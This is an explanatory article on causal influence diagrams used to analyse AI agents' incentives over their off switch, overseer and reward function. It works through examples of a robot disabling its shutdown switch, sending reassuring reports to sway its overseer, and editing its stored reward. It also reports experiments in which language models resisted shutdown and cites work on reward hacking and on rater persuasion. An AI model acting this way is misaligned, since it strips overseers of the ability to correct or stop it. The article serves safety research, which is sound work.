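# Causal influence diagrams and AI agents' incentives over their off switch, overseer and objective

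## What an incentive analysis asks, and the causal ideas behind it

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for an agent's choices, the things those choices may affect and the rewards the agent receives. Its arrows stand for causal influence, except that an arrow into a choice shows what the agent observes before it acts. Decision analysts began drawing the forerunners of these graphs in the 1970s to help people make good decisions. Since 2019, a group of AI safety researchers centred on DeepMind and Oxford has used CIDs to work out what a machine learning system would do if it pursued its training objective as well as possible.

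An incentive analysis examines whether an agent's best policy would interfere with its off switch, its overseer or its reward function, given what the agent earns reward for and what it can affect. An incentive here is a property of the decision problem and doesn't imply that the machine has feelings or motives. Roughly, an agent has an incentive to influence its off switch if doing so is part of how it can get the most reward. Designers can therefore look for incentives before they build anything, and often before they know the exact numbers.

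### Why shutdown can cost an agent something

An agent that earns reward for fetching coffee can have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. As Stuart Russell put it, in a line that Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023) quote to introduce the problem in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose that the agent's objective assigns an expected value v to carrying on and 0 to shutdown, that its overseer will press the switch with probability p, and that disabling the switch reduces the value by c. Leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − p)v and disabling it is worth v − c, so disabling it has the higher expected value whenever pv is greater than c. *Human Control* (2023) makes the same point about agents that learn from long-term reward, since shutdown deprives them of future reward.

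However, v measures success by the objective the designers wrote down, which may differ from the one they had in mind. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in the racing game Coast Runners by collecting the same power-ups over and over, without ever finishing the course. A sensible overseer would stop such an agent even though it is doing very well by its own objective.

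Telling an agent that its objective is mistaken does not remove its incentive to resist correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent that maximises a utility function U and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U\*. The agent still judges the proposed change by U, so the change looks bad. The reasoning about the off switch therefore applies equally to the reward function and to the overseers' beliefs about the agent. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite default incentives to resist.

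The general argument for expecting AI agents to resist shutdown is that almost any utility function gives an agent reason to prevent it. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks this argument needs more premises than its defenders supply. An agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and survival can serve one goal while damaging the set as a whole. He is also not persuaded by the experiments so far. In the most thorough one he discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would shut the model down. Three of the most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to comply cut the rate to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5 but left it at 72% in Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind then found that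 explaining how to comply removed the behaviour entirely in three leading models, which suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance.

Both sides can accept that whether a particular agent gains by resisting depends on its objective, its options and how its surroundings respond, which are the things a causal model represents.

### Causal graphs, structural functions and interventions

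A causes B if an outside intervention that changes A would also change B, as Carey and colleagues define it in their tutorial. A causal graph shows these relations as arrows between variables, with no cycles. An outside intervention on a node can affect its descendants, the nodes reached by following the arrows forward, but never its ancestors (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*).

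Carey uses a graph with a single arrow, from a sprinkler S to some grass H. S is 1 if the sprinkler works, and H is 1 if the grass is healthy. A structural causal model adds to this graph a structural function for each variable. The function sets the variable's value from the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and one exogenous factor, which stands for everything the model leaves out. All the randomness comes from the exogenous factors. The sprinkler's factor is a fair coin flip, so S is 1 half the time. The grass has a factor E that equals 1 with probability 0.1. H equals S when E is 0 and 1 − S when E is 1.

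If we observe healthy grass, the probability that the sprinkler works rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If a gardener instead lays healthy turf, this is the intervention do(H = 1), and we compute its effect by replacing the function for H with the constant 1 and leaving every other function unchanged. The grass is not an input to the sprinkler's function, so the probability that the sprinkler works stays at 0.5. In the direction of the arrow, from sprinkler to grass, the intervention do(S = 1) makes the grass healthy with probability 0.9, the same probability as when we observe a working sprinkler.

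An overseer who presses a switch because the agent is misbehaving, and an experimenter who presses it at random, differ in just this way.

### Potential responses and nested counterfactuals

The potential response H_{S=0} is the value that H, the health of the grass, would take under do(S = 0), with the exogenous factors as they are. In general, X_d is the value that X would take if the decision were d. Potential responses let us ask about what did not happen, such as how likely it is that grass we know is healthy would be healthy with the sprinkler off. To answer this, we first update the probabilities of the exogenous factors on the evidence, which gives a probability of 0.1 that E = 1, and then switch the sprinkler off. The grass is then healthy exactly when E = 1, so the answer is 10%.

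Another model can give a different answer while agreeing with this one about every observation and every intervention, so no experiment on sprinklers and lawns alone could tell the two apart. In one such model, 10% of lawns are healthy whatever the sprinkler does, 10% are unhealthy whatever it does, and 80% are healthy only when it is on. (Carey gives 5%, 5% and 90% for a model of this shape, but with those figures the two models disagree slightly under intervention.) With the 10%, 10% and 80% split, a healthy lawn has a 20% chance of being one that is always healthy, so the answer becomes 20%.

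This is why some statisticians distrust counterfactuals. Dawid (2014) prefers an approach to causality without potential responses or deterministic functions, and finds it more straightforward both philosophically and mathematically. In the analysis of agents, the objection applies less to an agent's reward function, which the designer writes and therefore knows, than to how a person's opinions would have developed under other influences, which nobody can observe.

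Incentive analysis also needs nested counterfactuals, which *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) explains with a system that recommends posts. The posts D affect the user's opinion O, and both affect the number of clicks U. Suppose, for illustration, that D is 1 for political posts and 0 for apolitical ones, and that O is 1 if the user's opinion has polarised. Suppose also that opinion follows the posts (O = D) and that the user makes 4 + 3O − D clicks a day. If the system usually chooses apolitical posts, it gets 4 clicks. Switching to political posts gives 4 + 3 − 1 = 6.

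The nested counterfactual U_{O_d} keeps the posts at their usual value and gives only the opinion the value it would have under d. With d = 1, it describes a polarised user who still sees apolitical posts, and it equals 4 + 3 = 7. Polarisation therefore adds 3 clicks, while the political posts themselves reduce clicks by 1. The gain of 2 from switching is the net of these effects and doesn't show either one separately. The same comparison, with an off switch or an overseer's judgement in place of the opinion, shows whether an agent can gain by influencing it.

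### Reading independence off a graph: d-separation

An agent's behaviour also depends on which observations give it useful information. We can often work this out from the graph alone using a property called d-separation, which is based on three small patterns. Shachter gives an everyday example of each in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*.

- In a chain, a stock's value yesterday affects its value today, which affects its value tomorrow. Yesterday's value helps to predict tomorrow's, until one knows today's. After that it adds nothing.
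- In a fork, the bias of a coin affects the result of every spin. Earlier spins are evidence about later ones, but an observer who already knows the bias learns nothing more from them.
- In a collider, a cold and a cat allergy both cause sneezing. The two are unrelated until the sneezing starts. Then they compete as explanations, and scratched furniture, a sign that there is a cat in the house, makes the cold less likely.

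Knowing the middle variable blocks a chain or a fork but opens a collider. Knowing an effect of the collider, such as a used handkerchief, also opens it. Two variables are d-separated given a set of known variables if every path between them contains a blocked chain, fork or collider. If so, they are independent given that set in every model with that graph.

If a path between two variables is open, they are dependent in almost all models with that graph, but not in every one. In Shachter's counterexample, a contest pays a prize when two fair coins match. Each coin has an arrow to the prize, yet seeing one coin doesn't change the probability of winning. The same limit applies to results about incentives. A graph can rule out an incentive for certain, but if it doesn't, it only admits the incentive, meaning that some choice of numbers would produce it.

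### What "optimal policy" assumes

A policy is a rule that takes what the agent observes and returns an action, possibly with some randomness. In the models of Everitt and colleagues, a decision node has no structural function, and choosing a policy means supplying one. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, so everything above about interventions and counterfactuals applies to it. A policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility, where utility is the sum of all the quantities the agent earns.

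This definition makes strong assumptions about the agent. The expectation uses the probabilities in the model, so an optimal agent acts as though it knew how its environment works, including how its overseer will react. The comparison covers every possible policy, so no scheme is too intricate for the agent to find. Even if disabling a switch raises expected utility by only a thousandth of a point, every optimal policy disables it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that results drawn from the graph alone cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

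If disabling the off switch neither gains nor loses the agent anything, one optimal policy disables it and another leaves it alone. Most definitions of an incentive in this field require something of every optimal policy, so under them the agent has no incentive to disable the switch, though an optimal agent might still do it.

Researchers accept these idealisations because training pushes a system towards higher reward, and so towards optimal behaviour. Experiments are needed to show how close trained systems get to the optimum.

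### From decision aid to prediction

The decision analyst Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966, and influence diagrams followed in the mid-1970s. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall that a single diagram replaced awkward decision trees. Shachter (1986), in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, supplied an algorithm that finds the optimal policy for any well-formed diagram. Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, describe causality as long "taboo" among decision analysts, although deciding how to intervene in the world is "an inherently causal concept". Judea Pearl had developed the theory of structural functions and the do operator. Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, a 1994 paper that went online much later, brought the two traditions together and introduced the name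 "causal influence diagram", though they required arrows to be causal only for variables that the decisions could affect, a weaker condition than today's. A sequel, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, showed that diagrams in a special "canonical" form could also support counterfactuals. These counterfactuals covered only variables downstream of a decision, so they could not show whether an agent would react to a changed instruction, which comes before the decision. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid described a fuller hybrid, with structural functions for everything except the decisions. The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues used causal diagrams to ask which variables an agent gains by observing or controlling. Its 2021 successor, *Agent Incentives*, formalized Dawid's hybrid as the structural causal influence model (SCIM). Influence diagrams had helped people make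 better decisions, and the paper proposed to "invert the perspective" and use them to predict what a trained system would do.

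## Drawing the diagram of an agent, its overseer and its off switch

A CID is a directed graph without cycles. Its chance nodes represent facts about the world, its decision nodes represent the agent's choices, and its utility nodes, which have no outgoing arrows, represent the agent's rewards. The arrows into a decision are called information links, and the agent's choice can depend only on the nodes where these links start. Everitt and colleagues gave this definition in *Agent Incentives*, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) builds on it to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

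### The switch example

A robot has an off switch, which its overseer will press with probability 0.2. The robot gets a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. Before it learns whether the overseer will press the switch, the robot can leave the switch alone or disable it and lose 1 from its reward. A diagram with four nodes can describe this situation.

| Node | Type | Value |
|---|---|---|
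| H, the overseer's instruction | chance | 0 (shut down) with probability 0.2, otherwise 1 |
| D, the robot's choice | decision | 0 (leave the switch) or 1 (disable it) |
| S, the robot's state | chance | 1 (running) if H = 1 or D = 1, otherwise 0 |
| U, the robot's reward | utility | 10S − D |

The arrows run from H and D to S, and from S and D to U. The diagram with these arrows alone is a CID. The numbers and rules in the last column turn it into a structural causal influence model (SCIM). A SCIM has a graph, a finite set of possible values for each node, one exogenous factor per node, a probability distribution under which these factors are independent of each other, and a structural function for every node except the decisions. Only the factor for H matters here, because it determines whether the overseer presses. The parents of S and U fully determine their values.

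The robot observes nothing before it chooses, so a policy is a probability q of disabling the switch. Leaving the switch alone earns 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, and disabling it earns 10 − 1 = 9. A policy earns 8(1 − q) + 9q = 8 + q on average, so the only optimal policy is to disable the switch every time.

Everitt and colleagues noted in their first paper on incentives that an agent's beliefs often matter as much as the facts. If training had led the robot to expect a press only one time in twenty, it would value leaving the switch alone at 9.5, and would therefore leave the switch alone.

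### Which variables get a node

The diagram leaves out the switch's wiring and the overseer's reasons for pressing it. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) give two conditions for an accurate diagram. First, it should have a directed path from X to Y if and only if an outside intervention on X could change Y. Second, if two variables remain dependent once we know some others, the diagram should not d-separate them given those others.

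Diagrams with different amounts of detail can meet both conditions. The wiring is a step between D and S, so the arrow from D to S can stand for it. A common cause is harder to leave out. If a motor fault makes the overseer more likely to press and also makes the robot's work worth less, the fault needs its own node, with arrows to both H and U, because the exogenous factors of H and U have to be independent.

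A variable also needs its own node if we want to ask about it. The usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error, has a single node for the whole state of the environment, including the machinery that computes the reward. To find out whether the agent would gain by tampering with its reward function, the modeller has to give the function's parameters their own node.

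Common effects can matter as much as common causes. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, calls a graph "value sufficient" if it contains every shared effect of any two of its variables. Someone who thinks orange juice and a medicine are unrelated will value them separately until they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. Similarly, a motor fault and a disabled switch might together cause a fire. Vassend gives an algorithm that starts from a value-sufficient graph and adds a utility node for each variable that matters in its own right, with arrows from that variable and its direct effects. This helps to work out what a sensible objective would depend on, but it can't establish what a trained robot's reward depends on, because the designers may have overlooked the risk of fire.

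### What counts as the decision, and what the agent observes

In the switch example, the decision is a single action. A modeller can also treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, and the individual actions then become chance nodes that depend on the policy and the agent's observations. This helps if the overseer reads the robot's code before deciding whether to switch it off, because the overseer is then reacting to the policy. But the decision now comes before all the observations, so the diagram no longer shows directly whether a particular action responds to an instruction.

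If we add an information link from H to D, the robot sees the overseer reach for the switch in time to disable it, and it has four deterministic policies instead of two. The best policy is to disable the switch only when the overseer is about to press it, which gives an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8. The rest of the model stays the same, because D is a decision and has no structural function to rewrite.

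The links also show what the agent remembers. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent already knows how its environment works, it needs a link only from the current state. If it has to learn this, it also needs links from past states and rewards, which give it evidence about the environment.

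### Which reward to draw

The utility node should represent the reward that the agent's training maximises. After training, developers often freeze a system's parameters and stop giving it reward. Everitt and colleagues argue that the system still acts *as if* it were optimising its training reward, so we can still use that reward to predict its behaviour.

The same goes for the causal assumptions built into training. If a system learns to answer questions from labels that its answers could not affect, then once in use it goes on acting as though its answers had no effect on the world, even if they do. Now suppose a second system forecasts share prices, and its trainers take the label from the market after traders have read the forecast. This system can earn full reward by predicting that a company's shares will be worthless, if enough traders believe it and the company goes bankrupt. The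 two systems may look identical to their users, but only the second system's diagram has an arrow from the answer to the state of the world. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which develops much of this theory, points out that two common learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, also make different causal assumptions about the environment, and that these determine how a user's interventions affect what the agent learns.

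The designers' goals belong in the utility node only if they are part of the reward. Similarly, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an incentive developers add to a personal AI assistant has no effect, however it is described, unless it enters the agent's decision problem.

### How far ahead to look

A diagram of repeated action can cover any number of steps, and the number can change whether the robot disables its switch. Suppose the robot earns 10 for each day it works, the switch has a 0.2 chance of being pressed each day, and disabling it reduces the robot's reward by 3 instead of 1. Over a single day, leaving the switch alone earns an expected 8 and disabling it earns 7, so the robot leaves it alone. Over two days, with no restart after a shutdown, disabling the switch on the first morning earns 20 − 3 = 17, while leaving it alone on both days earns an expected 0.8 × (10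 + 8) = 14.4. The robot now disables the switch, because a shutdown on the first day would also lose it the second day's reward.

The diagram should therefore cover all the time steps over which training sums the reward. Long sequences take a lot of computation, though. Jensen and Nielsen (2011), in *Probabilistic Decision Graphs for Optimization under Uncertainty*, warn that methods for solving influence diagrams can scale badly with the number of decisions.

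### Reducing many decisions to one

The two-day problem has two decisions, but most of the tests for incentives apply only to diagrams with one. The usual solution is to fill in a policy for each later decision, a method Everitt and colleagues take from Shachter's *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams* (2016). For the two-day robot, this takes three steps.

1. Choose a rule for the second day. With a cost of 3, the best rule for a robot whose switch still works is to leave it alone, since 8 is more than 7.
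2. Turn the second day's decision into a chance node, with this rule as its structural function. The information links into it become ordinary causal arrows.
3. Solve for the first day's decision, which is now the only one. This gives the comparison between 17 and 14.4.

The answer depends on which rule we fill in. If the rule made the robot stop work after one day, it would earn nothing on the second, and leaving the switch alone would again be better, by 8 to 7. The usual method is therefore to work backwards from the last decision, filling in the best rule each time. This works if the best rule for a later decision doesn't depend on the policy for an earlier one, which is true of an agent that remembers enough. It can fail for a forgetful agent. Suppose disabling costs 1 again and the robot can't remember or check whether it has already disabled the switch. On the second day, it should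 disable the switch if its policy on the first day was to leave the switch alone, and otherwise save the money.

### Common mistakes and how to catch them

A diagram can get every probability right and still be wrong about causes. In the switch example, the values of H and D settle the robot's reward, so a modeller might draw arrows to U from H and D and leave out the one from S. With U = 10 × max(H, D) − D, every policy produces the same probabilities as before, and the robot still prefers to disable the switch. But no path leads from the robot's state to its reward, so the robot appears indifferent to whether it is running. Watching the robot can't reveal the error, but intervening by disabling the switch and then cutting the power can. The reward is then −1 according to the correct diagram and 9 according to the faulty one.

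An arrow can also point the wrong way. For example, the robot may see a lamp that lights up when the overseer gives the shutdown instruction. If the modeller draws the arrow from the lamp to the instruction, the probabilities can again come out right, but the diagram implies that changing the instruction would have no effect on the lamp, and so none on the robot. The modeller can catch this error by switching the lamp on by hand and checking whether the overseer gives the instruction.

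Both cases follow examples in an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, where Everitt and colleagues use them to show that older, weaker definitions of a causal diagram are not enough, because they also accept the faulty diagrams. An analysis of incentives needs arrows that are causal throughout the graph, including upstream of the decision.

Another mistake is to leave out a path from the agent to the overseer. Suppose the robot has a third option, sending a reassuring report that cuts the chance of a press from 0.2 to 0.02 but subtracts 0.5 from the robot's utility. This earns 0.98 × 10 − 0.5 = 9.3, which is better than disabling the switch. If the diagram has no arrow from D to H, the report seems to earn only 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, and the model predicts that the robot will never send it. Testers could detect the missing arrow by choosing the robot's actions at random, including the report, and comparing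 how often the overseer presses after each one. However, an agent that searches more widely than its testers may find a way to influence the overseer that they never tried.

Designers can also easily draw the reward they intended instead of the one the robot gets. Suppose they think that a robot running against instructions is worth −10. If U included this, leaving the switch alone would still earn 8, but disabling it would earn 8 − 2 − 1 = 5, so the diagram would predict that the robot leaves its switch alone. But the robot they trained gets 10 whenever it runs, so it disables the switch. The error shows up in deployment, but checking U against the code that computes the reward would catch it sooner.

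### When the causal structure changes

Disabling the switch stops the overseer's instruction from affecting the robot's state. The CID still has an arrow from H to S, but the structural function for S ignores H when D = 1. A decision tree would show the change directly. The "leave" branch would split into a press, worth 0, and no press, worth 10, while the "disable" branch would lead straight to 9.

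Drawing every arrow that might exist works when there are only a few possible structures, but it becomes awkward if the robot could build a second robot or the overseer could install a new switch. Everitt and colleagues list this as a limitation of graphical models in general, and note that decision trees and game trees are more flexible but less compact.

A related difficulty is that a change to how an agent works may not show up in the graph. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, drew an agent with an input terminal through which people could update its objective. The diagram covers three time steps and splits each state of the world into the terminal and everything else. It fits the same agent without its safety layer equally well, because it shows which variables influence which, but not how. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021)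 recalls that safety methods of this type, which aim to make an agent indifferent to changes in its objective, proved much harder to draw than expected. It recommends using two diagrams in some cases, to make the role of the agent's learning system more explicit.

Another response is to redraw the diagram as circumstances change. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws a CID of its own task, uses it to choose actions, and revises it after each interaction. This may help the agent reason about risks. But the diagram shows the agent's own account of its objective, so it is weak evidence about what its training rewarded.

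*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) offers a better way to model agents that act over long periods. Its structural causal decision model makes two main changes to the SCIM. It can limit which actions are available in each situation, and it can leave some starting variables open, with no probabilities or function attached. For the robot, the open variables would be whether, at the start of the day, it is running and its switch works. A structural causal decision process then adds a discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts compared with an earlier one, and a rule that carries the end of one period over to the start of the next, so one day's diagram can represent any number of days.

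In the switch example, suppose the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 again, the robot works indefinitely, and each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before. Always leaving the switch alone is then worth 8 / (1 − 0.72), or about 28.6, while disabling it on the first day is worth 100 − 1 = 99. The advantage of disabling the switch has grown from 1 to about 70.

Open variables also let modellers join small models together. If two parts of a problem share only a few variables, and a d-separation condition holds, modellers can solve the later part first for each combination of values of those variables. With 1,000 possible policies in each part and 10 such combinations, this takes about 11,000 evaluations instead of a million. The models also represent memory explicitly. Modellers usually assume that an agent with partial information combines everything it has seen into an ideal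 summary. Benthall and Lujan can instead model an agent that remembers a single bit, or one that gives up some utility for a more accurate memory.

The graph for one period is still fixed, so this doesn't solve the problem of new switches or new robots. The framework so far covers only one agent, and Benthall and Lujan do not extend the tests for incentives to it.

### Software

The calculations in the switch example are easy to do by hand, but larger diagrams need a computer. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a free Python library for this. The user lists the arrows, says which nodes are decisions and utilities, and adds probabilities and functions if they are available. With these, PyCID can find an optimal policy, calculate expected utility under an intervention and, for several agents, find equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing only its own policy. It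 can also generate random diagrams, which helps in finding counterexamples to a conjecture.

PyCID's incentive tests need only the graph and work on diagrams with one decision. They show whether a graph admits an incentive but not how large it is, though the library can also calculate the value of information as a number. In 2021 Fox and colleagues planned to add full structural causal models, which nested counterfactuals require, and incentive tests for several decisions and several agents. The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page, for version 0.8.2, still describes the incentive tests as covering single-decision diagrams. As of August 2025, the code had last been changed in September 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Benthall and Lujan are developing a separate library, scikit-agent, for their own models.

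## Testing whether the agent gains by controlling the switch, the overseer or its objective

The robot in the switch example disables its switch because doing so earns 9 instead of 8. We needed every number in the model to work that out, but two graphical tests use only the diagram's arrows. The first finds the variables that the agent would gain from controlling if it could. The second narrows these down to the variables that the agent's decision can influence.

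### What control would be worth

Carey illustrates the value of control with a game that pays 1 for guessing how a fair coin has landed. A player who can't see the coin wins half the time. If the player could also place the coin, they would put it heads up, guess heads and win every time, so control of the coin is worth 0.5.

In a SCIM, gaining control of a variable X means replacing its structural function with another function, g, of the same inputs. X has positive value of control if

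max_π E[U] < max_{π, g} E[U_g]

The left side is the most the agent can earn as things stand, and the right side is the most it can earn if it chooses both its policy π and the new function g. In the switch example, the robot would replace the rule for the instruction H with the constant 1, so that the overseer never presses the switch. It would then leave the switch alone and earn 10 instead of 9, so controlling whether the overseer presses the switch is worth 1.

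Control can also benefit the agent by giving it better information. Suppose the robot has a warning lamp that should light up before a press, but is broken and never does. If the robot could fix the lamp, it would disable the switch only when a press was coming, and would earn 9.8. Control of the lamp is therefore worth 0.8, although the lamp affects only the robot's choice.

To test for value of control, we first delete the useless information links, which come from observations that tell the agent nothing more about its reward, given its other observations and its choice. A graph admits positive value of control for X if and only if a directed path from X to a utility node remains. Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and noticing whether his newspaper has come. The weather affects the grass, so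 he would gain from controlling it. The forecast affects the grass through his decision, so he could gain from making it more accurate. The newspaper also has a path to the grass through his decision, but that path starts with a useless link, so he would gain nothing by controlling the newspaper. Before this test, researchers knew only that a variable needs some directed path to utility, which does not rule out the newspaper.

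Everitt and colleagues proved in *Agent Incentives* that the test is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the test finds no path, control of X has no value in any model with that graph. The proof uses the fact that an agent can ignore useless observations without losing reward. If the agent controls X, it can choose the best new function for X and an optimal policy that ignores those observations. X then cannot affect the reward, so restoring X's original function leaves the reward unchanged. The agent could therefore have done just as well without controlling X.

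Completeness means that whenever the test finds a path, control of X is worth something in at least one model with that graph, so no test that uses only the graph could rule out more. The proof builds such a model. If the path avoids the decision, X is normally 0, each later node on the path copies the one before it, and setting X to 1 raises the reward from 0 to 1. If the path runs through the decision, X works like the broken lamp. The normal value of X wipes out a signal the agent needs to choose well, and changing X restores the signal.

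### Why this overstates what an agent will do

Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather, but he can't. Similarly, the robot would gain from controlling the overseer's instruction but can't, because no arrow leads into H. In the diagram of a system that recommends posts, every variable except the decision passes the test, including users' opinions before they saw any posts.

The value of control is still useful as a warning because it identifies the variables the agent would have an incentive to control if it found a way to influence them. It doesn't show whether the agent has found such a way.

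### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues therefore defined a second concept, the instrumental control incentive, which takes the agent's own abilities into account. It uses the nested counterfactual U_{X_d}, the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have under decision d while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some d makes the expected value of U_{X_d} differ from the expected value of U, given what the agent observes.

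To picture this, Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's reward, the agent has a control incentive on X.

To test for a control incentive on the robot's state S, we compare two cases. In the first, the robot follows the optimal policy, disables the switch and earns 9. In the second, it still disables the switch and loses 1 for doing so, but S takes the value it would have had if the robot had left the switch alone, so the robot shuts down whenever the overseer presses. It then earns 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 on average. Because 7 differs from 9, the robot has a control incentive on shutdown.

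By contrast, there is no control incentive on the overseer's press, H, even though setting H directly would raise the expected reward by 1. The robot's decision doesn't affect H, so H takes the same value whichever decision we imagine, and the expected reward is 9 in both cases.

A graph admits a control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, or ends at X if X is itself the utility. This criterion is sound because, without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the reward, so swapping in the value that X would have under another decision leaves the reward unchanged. To show that the criterion is complete, we can again take a path and let each node copy the one before it, with every other variable fixed at 0. The optimal decision is then 1 and earns 1, but the reward falls to 0 if X behaves as though the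 decision were 0.

A control incentive can depend on what the agent has seen. If the robot sees the overseer reach for the switch before it chooses, it disables the switch and earns 9. If it disabled the switch but was shut down anyway, as it would have been had it left the switch alone, it would earn −1, so it has a control incentive on shutdown. If it sees that no press is coming, it stays on whether or not it disables the switch, so it has no such incentive.

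Testing variables one at a time can also miss an incentive to control several of them together. Suppose a press works only if two relays are both intact, and the robot disables the switch by jamming both. Restoring only one relay would leave the robot running and still earning 9, so in this model there is no control incentive on either relay. Restoring both would cut the reward to 7. Carey's thesis extends the definition to sets of variables, which covers cases like this one. The graphical test doesn't miss this case, because both relays lie on a path from the decision to the reward.

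### A lever that the agent may not pull

When disabling the switch reduces the robot's reward by 3 instead of 1, the robot leaves the switch alone and earns 8. But if only its state changed as though it had disabled the switch, the robot would never shut down and would avoid the penalty, so it would earn 10. Since 10 differs from 8, the robot still has a control incentive on shutdown.

The graph is the same in both cases, and so is the result of the test. With a cost of 1, the robot resists shutdown to get the benefit, and with a cost of 3 it accepts shutdown to save the money. The test shows that the agent can affect its reward by influencing whether it is shut down. We need the numbers to learn whether it will use that influence, and in which direction.

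Removing every control incentive would not make sense either. A coffee robot has a control incentive on the coffee, and without any such incentives it would have no reason to do anything. Designers have to decide which variables the agent should be able to gain by influencing.

### The overseer's beliefs

In these terms, Russell's hypothesis that an advanced AI system would manipulate its overseer to get more reward means that the system would have a control incentive on the overseer's behaviour. In the original switch example, the robot has no such incentive because it can't influence the overseer. If the robot can send the reassuring report, a path runs from its decision through the overseer's belief, the press and the robot's state to the reward. The test flags everything on this path. The robot gets a reward of 9.3 by sending the report, but would get only 7.5 if the report left the overseer's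 belief unchanged.

The problem is harder to avoid when the reward comes from people. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* points out that developers train recommenders on likes and language models on human raters' feedback, and that people don't always reward the behaviour they want. Suppose a rater rewards any answer they believe is correct. A polished but wrong answer convinces them 80% of the time and a careful, correct one 70%, so the best policy is to give the polished answer. If the rater starts checking sources, and the polished answer then convinces them only half the time, the best policy is to give the careful one. In both cases the agent has a control incentive on the rater's belief, because it can earn the reward only by convincing the rater. The test therefore can't separate persuasion from good work here. To do that, a designer would have to model how the answer produces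 the belief, for example with separate nodes for the answer's accuracy and its polish.

### The stored reward function

The same test applies to the agent's objective once the diagram has a node for it. Suppose a file holds the reward that the robot gets for a day's work. The file normally contains 10, but the robot can change this to 100 by giving up 1 unit of reward, which it loses whether or not the overseer presses the switch. The robot can't disable the switch, which the overseer still presses with probability 0.2. The robot earns 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average if it leaves the file alone, and 0.8 × 100 − 1 = 79 if it edits the file. If it gave up the 1 but the file still contained 10, it would earn 7. The path from the decision through the file to the reward therefore accounts for 72 of the 79 that the robot earns by editing.

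Write-protecting the file removes the arrow from the decision to the file, which also removes the control incentive. But control of the file is still worth 80 − 8 = 72, which is how much the robot could gain from a hole in the protection that the designers overlooked. The value of control therefore shows how much the design relies on the protection, even when there is no control incentive.

A change in training can also cut paths. *MONA* (2025) applies the control incentive test to a method meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps to set up. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a path from each action to every later state and reward. An agent trained with MONA earns only an immediate reward and an overseer's approval for each action, so its paths end at the current step. The paper's theorem lists the variables on which each agent "has" a control incentive, but for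 variables on a path, the test shows only that the graph allows one. The test does prove that the MONA agent has no control incentive on later states and rewards, which is the result that matters for safety. The overseer's approval is still on a path, so the agent still has a stake in what the overseer thinks.

### Side effects

An agent can also change a variable that does nothing for its reward. A recommender might show persuasive videos simply because users already like to click on them, and their political views might shift as a result. To cover such cases, Carey introduces impact incentives in the third chapter of his thesis. He compares the optimal policies with a baseline policy, using a measure of distance. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy is expected to move it by more than a chosen amount from its value under the baseline. (The thesis restricts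 the definition to variables that the decision can't affect. This must be a slip, since the theorem that follows requires the opposite.)

A graph admits an impact incentive on a variable if and only if the agent's decision can affect both that variable and some utility node. The variable itself doesn't have to affect utility. No policy can change a variable that the decision can't affect. If the decision can't affect any utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so the agent has no incentive to depart from the baseline.

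Suppose disabling the robot's switch also sets off a buzzer that affects nothing else in the model. If the baseline is "leave the switch alone", the three concepts give different results.

| Cost of disabling | Variable | Value of control | Reward, and reward if only this variable followed the other choice | Chance that the optimal policy changes it from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | overseer's press | 1 | 9 and 9 | 0 |
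| 1 | robot's state | 1 | 9 and 7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | buzzer | 0 | 9 and 9 | 1 |
| 3 | overseer's press | 2 | 8 and 8 | 0 |
| 3 | robot's state | 2 | 8 and 10 | 0 |
| 3 | buzzer | 0 | 8 and 8 | 0 |

The last column shows whether the robot pulls the lever, which the control incentive doesn't determine. We had to solve the model to find this. The graphical test for impact incentives is even more permissive than the one for control incentives, and flags the buzzer and the robot's state at either cost.

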